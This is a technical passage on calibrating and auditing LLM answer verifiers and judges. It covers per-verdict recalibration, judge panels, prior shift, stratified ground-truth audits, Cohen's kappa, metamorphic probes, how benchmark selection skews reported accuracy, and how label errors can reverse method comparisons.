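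Almost all of the gain came from using a separate probe for each verdict. With one shared map, separate probes raised average agreement by 0.84 to 5.26 percentage points, depending on the classifier and dataset. Adding separate maps then changed it by less than 0.03 points. When both verdicts shared a probe, separate maps helped most for the Beaver classifier on one dataset, where they raised agreement from 86.7% to 88.9%, compared with 92.0% for separate probes. Separate probes can help more because each can use different evidence, such as signs of a missed violation for one verdict and of an unnecessary block for the other, while a separate map can only reinterpret an existing score.

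Separate reliability diagrams for an answer grader's accepting and rejecting verdicts would show whether their calibration differs enough to justify separate recalibration maps. If the difference is small, splitting the labels between two maps only makes each map less precise.

### Calibrating a panel of judges

An evaluator with several judges can combine their votes into one probability and fit a calibration map to it. Evaluators commonly keep the most accurate judges and drop the rest. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues that this discards information, because even a judge that is usually wrong can be useful once its error rate is known.

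Suppose that correct and wrong answers are equally common and that judges err independently. A vote from a judge with accuracy a then multiplies the odds of the verdict it votes for by a / (1 − a). That factor is 9 for a judge with 90% accuracy, 7/3 for one with 70% and 3/7 for one with 30%. If the first two vote "correct" and the third votes "wrong", the odds of "correct" are 9 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 49, a probability of 0.98. If all three vote "correct", the odds are 9, a probability of 0.90. Without the third judge, the probability would be 0.95 in both cases. Li proves that when accuracies are known, adding a judge never raises the expected log loss or Brier score of the best possible combination. In practice, the accuracies are estimates, and judges built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

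Li tested this on four benchmarks that ask which of two responses is better, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. Before calibration, selecting judges helped. On JudgeBench, the log loss was 0.589 for the five most accurate judges and 1.224 for the full panel. After calibration, the full panel did better, with a log loss of 0.016 compared with 0.019 for the top five on JudgeBench, and 0.006 compared with 0.013 on RewardBench 2.

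These last figures may be poor evidence about the judges. In one test on JudgeBench, the map raised accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9% while leaving the order of the scores almost unchanged. Such a map can change accuracy only by moving the cut-off between the two outcomes. Accuracy could therefore reach 99.9% only if one cut-off separated the outcomes almost perfectly or if nearly all the pairs had the same label. The second explanation seems more likely, because calibration also raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. If so, a map that returned nearly 1 for every pair would have a very low log loss however the judges voted. The theoretical argument for keeping weak judges still holds, but the measured advantage is weak evidence for it.

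### When the share of correct answers changes

Even a well-fitted calibration map can fail on new responses, and the simplest cause is a change in the share that are correct. Suppose a verifier is calibrated on 1,000 responses, half of them correct, and gives a probability of 0.9 to 90 of the correct responses and 10 of the wrong ones. The evaluator then moves to a harder benchmark where only one response in ten is correct. If the verifier otherwise behaves the same, it still gives 0.9 to 18% of correct responses and 2% of wrong ones, but now only half of the responses given 0.9 are correct.

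| Share correct | Correct responses rated 0.9 | Wrong responses rated 0.9 | Share correct among those rated 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 90 / 100 = 0.9 |
| 10% | 18 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 18 / 36 = 0.5 |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a response with a given score is correct are the odds for the whole set, multiplied by how much more often correct responses get that score than wrong ones do. The second factor describes the verifier and carries over to the new set. Only the first factor changes. If π is the old share of correct responses and π′ the new one, the adjusted probability p′ satisfies

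p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

For p = 0.9, π = 0.5 and π′ = 0.1, the right side is 9 × (1/9) / 1 = 1, so p′ is 0.5. By the same rule, a stated probability of 0.5 should fall to 0.1. Temperature scaling would leave it at 0.5, so it cannot make this correction.

With three grades, the evaluator multiplies each grade's probability by its new share π′ₖ divided by its old share πₖ, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose the vector (0.79, 0.18, 0.04) is calibrated where 60% of responses are correct, 30% wrong and 10% off-task. If the correct and wrong shares swap, the multipliers are 0.5, 2 and 1, and the vector becomes (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). This is equivalent to adding ln(π′ₖ / πₖ) to each grade's score, which is per-grade scaling with offsets calculated from the shares.

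The share of correct responses in the new data is often unknown. The tests in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) include a standard method that estimates it from unlabelled responses. The method corrects the probabilities using a first guess at the share, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. A benchmark score reports this same share, so an error in the estimate affects both the score and the corrected probabilities.

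All of this assumes that the verifier scores correct and wrong responses as it did before, which is doubtful when the responses come from a different model. A stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, but those it does give may be more plausible and receive higher probabilities. The second factor in Bayes' rule then changes too, and correcting only for the shares of correct and wrong responses is not enough.

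### Moving a map to a new task

Afrin and Shihab prove that without some such assumption, no repair based on unlabelled responses can be guaranteed to work. For example, a verifier might give every response on two new benchmarks a probability of 0.8, when 90% of the responses are correct on one benchmark and 40% on the other. An evaluator cannot tell the benchmarks apart from the unlabelled data, so they must use the same adjusted probability for both, and it will be off by at least 0.25 on one of them.

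Comparing the share of correct answers on the old and new tasks is not a reliable check either, even though it requires labels. Suppose a verifier is calibrated on the old task, where it assigns a probability of 0.75 to half the responses and 0.25 to the other half. On a new task, it could assign the same probabilities when 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are correct. Half the responses would be correct on each task, but every probability on the new one would be off by 0.5.

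Afrin and Shihab tested how often maps fail in practice by having thirteen language models judge responses to eight kinds of task, including mathematics, multiple-choice questions, summaries and code. The judges stated their probabilities as numbers. Across 1,176 transfers from one task to another, the difference between the two tasks in the share of correct answers was only weakly related to how well a map worked. The correlation was 0.25 with responses from one model, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 with responses from another. Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for a temperature fitted on 16 labels from the new task.

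The comparison changes both the map and the source of the labels, so it does not show how much each contributed. The judges were also very poor before repair. In the main set of transfers, their average Brier score was 0.414 in the version that counts one probability, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would score by always answering 0.5. A high temperature moves every probability towards 0.5, which would help such judges on almost any task. A verifier that is already nearly calibrated has less to gain from 16 labels and could more easily end up worse.

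Transfer can fail even between similar tasks. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests ways of calibrating models' confidence in their own answers. One variant based on token probabilities had a low calibration error on data similar to what it was fitted on. When it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another, it did worse than the raw token probabilities.

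Nandakishore tested Laya on a task it had not been trained for, checking 120 claims against short business documents. Its accuracy was 61.7%, and the AUROC of its confidence for detecting errors was 0.589, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. A calibration map could have lowered Laya's confidence to match its accuracy, but it could not have shown which answers to trust.

A small sample from the new task also limits which calibration map an evaluator can fit. If 3% of responses are off-task, a random sample of 16 labeled responses has a 61% chance of including none of them. Such a sample may be enough to fit a temperature, but not an offset for the off-task grade.

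## Testing a verifier against ground truth

An audit compares a verifier's verdicts and probabilities with carefully checked labels to estimate how often the verifier is right on the responses it will grade. Labels cost far more than verdicts, so evaluators mainly have to decide which few hundred responses people should label. They can also use probes, test cases whose correct grade they already know. Probes need little or no labelling and can reveal faults that would rarely show up in a random sample.

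### Choosing and labelling the sample

The evaluator first defines the population, which is all the responses the results should apply to, such as every answer that four models gave to one benchmark. A ready-made test set like VerifierBench can't replace this population because it contains only responses on which earlier graders disagreed.

The evaluator then divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws responses at random from each. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) groups responses by the judge's confidence into strata of about equal size. One of its methods allocates labels in proportion to each stratum's size. If 3% of verdicts are "off-task", a stratum for them would get only 15 of 500 labels under this method, so an evaluator who cares about that grade should give it more.

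Badly calibrated confidence does not bias the audit. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the evaluator uses confidence only to sort responses into strata, then samples at random within each stratum and weights the results by stratum size.

The sample should also cover different domains and answer forms. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), whose *VerifyBench* is a different benchmark from the one by Li and colleagues, found that GPT-4o correctly graded 94.8% of responses with numerical answers, 87.1% of those with several values, and 78.1% of those with equations. A separate stratum for every combination would leave few labels in each. Five confidence groups, four domains and four answer forms give 80 strata, so 500 labels would provide about six per stratum. It is more practical to sort each confidence group by domain and answer form and take responses at regular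 intervals from a random starting point.

At least two people should grade each response independently, without seeing the verifier's verdict or confidence, which could sway them towards agreeing with it. They need the question, the reference answer and the full response, and they should flag faulty questions and references separately. A third person settles disagreements. Chen and colleagues let annotators skip answers from unfamiliar fields and had better-qualified annotators grade those answers later.

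*Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) audits its judge on 60 cases, twelve from each of five strata. Two raters who could not see the judge's decisions agreed on 52 cases, and adjudication settled the other eight. The judge matched the final labels in 50 cases. It accepted 16 of the 26 correct responses and none of the 34 incorrect ones, so all ten errors were false rejects. Each involved a paraphrase, an alias or a different unit, and all came from one dataset. With only 34 incorrect responses, the true false-accept rate could still be as high as about 9%.

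### From labels to a confusion matrix

Suppose a verifier has graded 10,000 responses and the evaluator labels 100 from each of five strata. The figures are invented.

| Verdict and confidence | Responses | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong | Labelled off-task | Responses per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.95 or more | 5,000 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| Correct, below 0.95 | 1,000 | 75 | 22 | 3 | 10 |
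| Wrong, 0.95 or more | 2,800 | 3 | 96 | 1 | 28 |
| Wrong, below 0.95 | 900 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 9 |
| Off-task, any confidence | 300 | 5 | 15 | 80 | 3 |

To estimate the population's confusion matrix, the evaluator multiplies each count by the number of responses that each label represents, then adds the weighted counts across strata with the same verdict.

| True grade | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong | Verdict off-task | Total |
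|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5,650 | 354 | 15 | 6,019 |
| Wrong | 320 | 3,228 | 45 | 3,593 |
| Off-task | 30 | 118 | 240 | 388 |

The diagonal sums to 9,118, so the verifier is right on about 91% of the population. It is right on only 82% of the labelled responses, because the sample has a disproportionate number of doubtful cases. Sensitivity is 5,650 / 6,019, or 0.94, and specificity is 0.91. The weights matter most for the off-task grade. The verifier found 80 of the 94 off-task responses in the sample (85%), but only an estimated 240 of 388 in the population (62%). That estimate is fragile, because one off-task response that the verifier confidently graded "wrong" represents 28 responses in the population. Without it, the estimate would be 67%.

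With πⱼ for a stratum's share of the population, aⱼ for the share of its labelled verdicts that are right, and nⱼ for its number of labels, the overall accuracy and its standard error are

accuracy = Σ πⱼaⱼ

standard error = √(Σ πⱼ²aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) / nⱼ)

The standard error here is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 500 responses drawn at random from the whole population. The larger benefit is having 100 labels for "off-task" verdicts instead of about 15.

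These estimates depend on random sampling. Without it, we would know only that 409 verdicts are right and 91 are wrong. The other 9,500 could all be wrong or all be right, so the accuracy could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* calls such limits identification bounds.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts that match the labels, and it depends heavily on the mix of responses. If 90% of responses are correct, a verifier that accepts everything agrees with 90% of the labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

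κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the verifier assigned its verdicts at random in the same proportions. To calculate Pₑ, the evaluator multiplies each grade's share of the verdicts by its share of the labels and adds the products. For the verifier that accepts everything, Pₑ is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, so κ is 0. A verifier that accepts 850 of 900 correct responses and rejects 50 of the 100 others also agrees with 90% of the labels, but its Pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its κ is 0.44. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and the three-grade matrix above gives 0.83.

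Some published verifier accuracies are lower than the score a verifier would get by rejecting every response. VerifyBench-Hard, the difficult companion set to VerifyBench by Yan and colleagues, contains 291 correct and 709 wrong responses, so rejecting all of them would score 70.9%. On this set, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 70.6% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 62.4%.

A verifier can also have high accuracy but low sensitivity. On the mathematics questions of the other VerifyBench, Li and colleagues found that the fine-tuned verifier xVerify-8B was right on 81.6% of responses but accepted only 55.8% of the correct ones. These figures imply that at most 42% of the responses were correct, so the verifier could score well by rejecting incorrect ones. For some other verifiers, the paper's tables give the same accuracy but very different sensitivities, which suggests that a few entries are mixed up, but the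 figures for xVerify-8B are the same in both tables.

Kappa varies with the share of responses that are correct, even if the verifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. When both are 0.95, κ is 0.90 if half the responses are correct, 0.76 if 90% are, and 0.41 if 98% are. Kappas from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. In the audit of 60 cases, the judge made only false rejects, but readers couldn't tell this from the kappa of 0.645. A published confusion matrix lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

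### Probes with known results

The probes in this table use the earlier question of which positive x satisfies 4x² = 9, with the reference answer 3/2.

| Probe | Example | What the probabilities should do |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent rewrite | the response is "1.5" or "3/2." | "correct" stays as high as for "3/2" |
| Near-miss wrong answer | "2/3", "−3/2" or "1.51" | "correct" falls close to 0, "wrong" rises close to 1 |
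| Empty response | no text, or only "Let me think" | "off-task" rises close to 1 |
| Swapped reference | the reference becomes 5/2, the response stays "1.5" | "correct" falls close to 0 if the prompt says to trust the reference |
| Withheld reference | the verifier gets only the question and response | confidence falls as far as accuracy does |
| Changed prompt wording or label order | the prompt lists "off-task" first | all three probabilities stay the same |

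A verifier's probabilities can reveal a weakness even when its verdict stays the same. Suppose rewriting 3/2 as 1.5 lowers the probability of "correct" from 0.99 to 0.90. The verdict is still "correct", but the stated probability of error is ten times as high, and an evaluator with a threshold of 0.95 would no longer accept the response.

If swapping the reference barely changes the probabilities, the verifier is probably solving the problem itself or judging how convincing the response looks. Without a reference, the verifier can remain confident about 1.5, which it can easily check. But if the answer is an obscure date it can't check, its probability of "correct" should move towards the share of similar responses that are correct.

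Changing a verifier's prompt can greatly affect its accuracy. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested eight verifiers with their own prompt and with one adapted from xVerify. On VerifyBench-Hard, switching to the adapted prompt lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct from 88.7% to 75.4% and that of CompassVerifier-7B from 87.5% to 80.3%. Their own verifier, SCI-Verifier-8B, lost only 0.6 points. On another test set, however, the adapted prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-oss-20b from 70.3% to 78.1%. An audit result therefore applies to a verifier together with its prompt.

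### Rewrites that are correct by construction

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four rule-based checkers with equivalent rewrites of reference answers. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. A checker is certainly wrong if it rejects a rewrite that preserves the reference answer's mathematical meaning or accepts a version that changes it, so nobody has to label the results.

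Xin started from 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from existing mathematics datasets, and she generated the rest to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals. She applied 43 transformations in 14 categories, which gave 307,420 verdicts. The checkers were two configurations of Math-Verify, a string normaliser from DeepSeek-Math, and a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. She counted a rejection as an error only if the checker was supposed to handle that kind of input. For example, a checker that did not extract boxed answers was not penalised for missing them.

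| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Inputs with a verdict | Accepted where it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The cascade's failures were all crashes or parsing errors, while the other three checkers wrongly rejected equivalent answers. Most errors came from trivial formatting differences. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration. That configuration accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

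To test for false accepts, Xin changed whole-number answers by one. Three of the checkers rejected every changed answer. The cascade rejected them all when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more, because it tolerates a relative difference of 0.01%. Its overall false-accept rate, 16.0% of 1,287 answers, does not show this pattern.

The range from 53.8% to 95.2% somewhat overstates how different the checkers are. Each percentage covers only the categories a checker is meant to handle, so the number of rewrites per checker varies from 22,953 to 31,266. Without the generated answers, acceptance rates range from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade narrowly overtakes the string normaliser. These percentages also don't show how often the checkers reject correct answers in practice, because models don't produce the rewrites in these proportions.

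The same pairs can test a model-based verifier with few changes. The evaluator inserts each rewrite into an otherwise identical response, records all three probabilities, and compares them with those for the original. If the verifier's output varies between runs, the evaluator should run each pair several times. Here too, the evaluator needs to count missing verdicts separately. When Li and colleagues limited verifiers to eight output tokens, the Qwen3 models gave no valid verdicts. The evaluator must also check each rewrite against the question, because some questions require the answer in a particular form, such as a fraction in lowest terms.

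A full stop is unlikely to make a language model misgrade an answer, but deeper rewrites do. Zheng and colleagues had models rewrite reference answers in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general knowledge, for instance by factorising a formula. GPT-5 graded fewer than half of these items correctly in mathematics and in physics. This is closer to a worst case than a typical error rate, because the researchers favoured items on which models had disagreed with each other or with human experts. Language models also wrote these rewrites, so experts had to check them, whereas Xin's are correct by construction. If nearly all the rewrites are correct, a verifier that accepts every answer would score very well, so a test also needs wrong answers that are close to correct.

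### Withholding the reference

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured how much judges depend on a reference answer. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, with numerical answers such as a median efficiency or the number of papers that meet a condition. A program computed these answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices.

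Qwen3-14B answered every question in six set-ups. In one it had no outside material, in four it received passages from a literature search, and in the sixth it could also query the database of devices. Of the 4,530 answers, 20.4% were correct. Three judges then graded the answers in three conditions: with the reference answer and the permitted error margin, with the material the answering system had retrieved, or with only the question and the answer.

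| Judge | What it received | Agreement | κ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | reference | 99.4% | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | retrieved material | 86.1% | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | neither | 84.9% | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | reference | 88.4% | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
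| Qwen3-14B | retrieved material | 67.7% | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | neither | 55.2% | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | reference | 85.0% | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | retrieved material | 70.5% | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | neither | 49.2% | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Without a reference, Claude Opus 5.5 still agreed with the labels on 84.9% of the answers, but a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed on 79.6%. The retrieved passages helped it very little, probably because eight passages aren't enough to confirm a median drawn from hundreds of papers.

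A verifier can estimate overall accuracy almost correctly while misgrading many individual answers. With the retrieved material, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, even though it rejected a third of the correct answers, because it also accepted about as many wrong ones. The same error rates would not cancel out in a set with a different proportion of correct answers. Consistent grading does not guarantee accuracy either. When Han and colleagues had 300 answers graded again without the reference, 97.3% of the verdicts stayed the same.

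The errors also affected the comparison between set-ups. Without the reference, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers based on database queries, compared with 6% to 11% of those based on text searches. It estimated the database set-up's accuracy at 66.4%, when the actual figure was 52.6%. Qwen3-14B ranked the set-up without outside material first, although only 4.2% of that set-up's answers were correct. With the reference, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked all six set-ups correctly.

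The κ of 0.982 is probably close to the best a judge can do. The judge received the same error margins that the program had used to label the answers, so it only had to find the stated value and apply a known rule. Many questions have no rule this exact. The study recorded verdicts but not probabilities, so it can't show whether the judges were less confident without the reference.

Yan and colleagues found a similar effect on more ordinary reasoning questions. Withholding the reference answer lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 95.8% to 78.9%. Half of the graded responses were correct, so κ is twice the accuracy minus 1, and it fell from 0.92 to 0.58.

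### What the published benchmarks measure

A verifier's published accuracy depends on how researchers chose the test items. The scores that four papers report for xVerify-8B on six test sets show how large this effect is.

| Test set | How researchers chose the responses | Accuracy of xVerify-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VAR | responses to 24 datasets, some with rewritten answers | above 95% |
| VerifyBench (Yan) | one correct and one wrong response per question | 92.0% |
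| VerifyBench (Li) | one response to each of 3,989 science questions | 90.0% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | five models split three to two on the grade | 83.1% |
| VerifierBench | earlier graders disagreed | 78.0% |
| SCI-VerifyBench | five models disagreed, and 30% are rewrites | 75.2% |

Chen and colleagues trained and tested xVerify on VAR, a collection that includes multiple-choice, mathematical, short-answer and classification questions. People checked every label in VAR's test sets, one of which uses seven datasets absent from the training data. On that set's mathematics problems, the smallest xVerify model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 91.9% but an F1 score of only 80.0%. VAR can't test the off-task grade because its annotators marked a response as incorrect if it broke off without an answer or never settled on one.

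VerifyBench, by Yan and colleagues, covers general, logical and mathematical reasoning, with equal numbers of numerical, algebraic, multiple-choice and text answers. This balance makes accuracy easy to interpret but does not reflect the mix of answers a verifier grades in practice. Yan and colleagues also trained a small model using rewards from five verifiers. Verifiers with higher benchmark scores led to larger gains, which is encouraging, though five verifiers is a small sample.

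VerifyBench-Hard scores are harder to interpret because the benchmark contains only items, drawn from about 1.45 million responses, on which five selected models split three to two. With only two possible grades, either two or three of the five must be right on each item, so their average accuracy must be between 40% and 60%. Their reported average is slightly higher, at 61%, perhaps because some verdicts changed when the models graded the items again. These scores are therefore almost no evidence of how often the five models err on ordinary responses. Models not used in the selection did better, and gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B both scored 87.9%.

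Two benchmarks are called VerifyBench, which causes confusion, and Zheng and colleagues swap the descriptions of the two in their review of earlier work. In the VerifyBench by Li and colleagues, all the responses come from QwQ-32B, so the results may not carry over to models that write differently or make different mistakes.

SCI-VerifyBench, introduced with SCI-Verifier, has 350 real responses and 150 rewrites in each of five domains. It is the only one of these benchmarks with a large, separate set of rewrites for testing equivalence. SCI-Verifier-8B scored 86.3% on it and GPT-5 scored 84.9%, but SCI-Verifier was trained on data from the pipeline that produced the benchmark. Like VAR and both VerifyBench benchmarks, SCI-VerifyBench has only two grades and its published results concern verdicts, so an evaluator needs a separate audit to check a verifier's off-task grade or its probabilities.

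## What a disagreement between verifier and label means

When a verifier disagrees with a label, either one may be wrong. Sometimes both are defensible, because the question has two acceptable answers or because the verifier and the annotators followed different grading rules. An evaluator who counts every disagreement as a verifier error will therefore underrate a good verifier, but overwriting every contradicted label will replace some correct labels with incorrect ones.

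### Causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier erred | the reference for the tension in a rope is √6P/18, and the verifier rejects P/(3√6) | put in a number for P and compare the two values |
| The label or reference is wrong | the reference for Ohio's largest city is Cleveland, and the response is Columbus | answer the question from an independent source without looking at the response |
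| The question admits several answers | a question asks for an energy but leaves open which of two conventions applies | ask an expert whether the wording rules out either answer |
| A program extracted the wrong text | the response ends "x = 3/2, because (3/2)² = 9/4", and the program passes on 9/4 | compare the extracted text with the end of the full response |
| The rules for off-task differ | the response reasons at length and gives up; the label is "wrong" and the verdict "off-task" | regrade the response under one written rule |

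The rope and energy examples come from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit of six physics benchmarks. The energy question did not specify which of two standard spin operators it used, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four. The auditors fixed the question by stating the convention.

For each apparent model error, a physicist first checked the question and the reference, and judged the response only if both were sound. Of 308 apparent errors, the physicists attributed 194 to flawed questions or references, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. They assigned each case a single cause, so the 95 excludes any grader mistakes on flawed questions. Graders were at fault in 88 of 130 cases on the two benchmarks with rule-based graders, but in only 3 of 22 on UGPhysics, whose grader includes a language model.

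Extraction and grading rules are worth checking first, since both can matter a great deal and neither check requires an expert. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gives an example of mismatched rules. In 45 of 1,000 cases, the model judges passed a proof that a person had failed. The person had given 32 of those proofs 4 or 5 points out of 7. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to score a mostly correct proof with a gap as 1 or 6, and 6 was a pass.

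### How often the label is at fault

Suppose there are only two grades, a share e of the labels is wrong, a share v of the verdicts is wrong, and the errors are independent. The verifier and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the label is at fault in this share of disagreements:

e(1 − v) / [e(1 − v) + v(1 − e)]

If 3% of labels and 5% of verdicts are wrong, and these errors are independent, then out of 10,000 responses only the label is wrong on 285 and only the verifier is wrong on 485. The label is therefore wrong in 285 of 770 disagreements, or 37%. Both are wrong on another 15 responses. With two possible grades, the label and verdict match on these 15, so they look like agreement. With three grades, the label and verdict can differ even when both are wrong, as when a wrong response is labelled "correct" and the verifier grades it "off-task".

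A calibrated verifier's confidence gives the error rate for each group of verdicts. The table keeps the labels at 3% wrong.

| Verifier's confidence | Error rate of such verdicts | Disagreements in which the label is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 37% |
| 0.97 | 3% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 75% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 97% |

When a verifier contradicts a label, the label is more likely wrong than right only if the verifier's error rate is lower than the label's. The verifier's confidence must also be calibrated against ground truth, not the faulty labels. If 3% of labels are wrong and the verifier is right 99% of the time, the label is wrong in about 75% of disagreements. A verifier calibrated on those labels would have a confidence of only about 0.96, and using that figure would lower the estimate to about 43%.

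The weakest assumption is that errors in the label and the verifier's verdict are independent. If both rely on the same wrong reference answer, they share its error and don't disagree. Wrong references are easier to detect when the verifier grades without them or when people base the labels on the facts.

Models can also agree on a wrong answer when the label is right. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity benchmarks when at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the reference. If the models erred independently, this would rarely happen unless the reference was wrong. But an automated verifier checked about 1,000 flagged questions and found the reference right in 65.4%, wrong in 23.8%, and uncertain in most of the rest.

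### Blinded adjudication in the JEV study

To find out whether the verifier or the label is right, someone has to judge the disputed item without knowing which answer came from the label. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a study of when to pass uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge. They compared JEV, a commercial judge that returns label probabilities and no text, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The adjudication covered 990 items from three benchmarks. In JudgeBench and RewardBench, the task is to pick the better of two responses, and in HaluEval it is to decide whether supplied evidence supports an answer.

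A member of the research team decided all 163 items on which at least one judge's verdict differed from the label, plus 20 controls on which both verdicts matched it. This annotator saw neither the labels nor the verdicts, and a fixed procedure shuffled the order of paired responses. The annotator could answer that both responses were acceptable, that neither was, or that the question could not be decided. The protocol called for a second human annotator, but Claude Fable 5.1 did the second pass instead. An author then decided the 39 items on which the two passes differed.

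On JudgeBench, JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 69 pairs. Human reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 of them and with JEV on one, and left 11 undecided. JEV therefore scored lower on this benchmark because of its own errors, not because of faulty labels. The published counts also show how often each judge was right when it contradicted a label.

| Judge | Labels contradicted | Label right | Judge right | Undecided |
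|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 75 | 60 | 1 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 5 | 2 | 17 |

The label was usually right when the weaker judge disagreed with it, as the arithmetic predicts, but in most disputes with the stronger judge, neither side was clearly right. Both judges contradicted the label on 15 pairs, and the annotators left ten of those undecided, six because both responses were acceptable. An evaluator who insisted on choosing between label and verdict would have counted a fault in the benchmark question as an error in one of them.

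HaluEval gave the opposite result. Both judges contradicted the label on 26 of 240 answers, and the label was wrong on 24 of them. With the original labels, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 scored 86.7%. With 28 labels corrected, GPT-6 scored 98.3% and JEV scored 95.8%.

The evidence is stronger for the disputed items than for the undisputed ones. None of the 20 undisputed items checked as controls was found to have a wrong label, though two were undecided. With so few controls, up to about 15% of the undisputed labels could still be wrong. On RewardBench, the human and model passes agreed only weakly (kappa 0.29), so more of those decisions depended on the author's judgment.

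A stronger model can't replace people in settling these disagreements. In the study of mathematical proofs, GPT-5.5 regraded 40 disputed cases without seeing the earlier grades and contradicted the human grader in 45% of them. The paper treats this as a sign that many of the disputes were hard to settle, not as proof that the human grades were wrong. Some were about whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

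### How wrong labels can reverse a comparison

Wrong labels can also change which method looks best. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, asked two models short factual questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these raw confidences with alternatives such as Platt scaling and isotonic regression. They fitted the alternatives and chose among them using exact-match labels, which count an answer as correct only if it matches a listed reference after simple normalisation.

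On 141 held-out answers, the chosen alternatives had a Brier score 0.239 better than raw confidence when measured against exact-match labels. Against human labels for the same answers, with the probabilities unchanged, the alternatives were 0.103 worse than raw confidence (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166).

The reversal happened because every label error marked a correct answer as incorrect. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. For one correct answer, isotonic regression gave a probability of 0.72 and the model itself gave 1.00. The squared errors are 0.08 and 0, so the model's raw confidence does better. If that answer is wrongly labeled incorrect, the errors become 0.52 and 1.00, and isotonic regression does better.

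For two methods that give probabilities p and q, a label ℓ and a true grade y (each 1 for correct and 0 for wrong), the labels shift the difference between the Brier scores by

−2 × average of (p − q)(ℓ − y)

In the example, the shift for that answer is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56. A wrong label has no effect when both methods give the same probability. Errors that favour the same method add up, while those that favour different methods partly cancel. The overall rate of wrong labels is therefore not enough to tell whether a comparison is reliable.

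Using the alternatives chosen by exact match would have been a mistake. With a threshold of 0.8, they accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than raw confidence did, and only 7.8 fewer wrong ones.

The reversal was much weaker when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 255 new questions. Exact match again favoured the alternative, by 0.121, but under human labels the alternative was only 0.017 worse, and the interval included zero. The result also depended on the off-task rule, because counting the 32 abstentions as failures raised the difference to 0.051 and moved the interval above zero. The experiment shows that such a reversal can happen, but not that it is common. It concerned models' confidence in their own answers, though the formula applies equally to two verifiers compared on the same labels.

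### Error rates in major benchmarks

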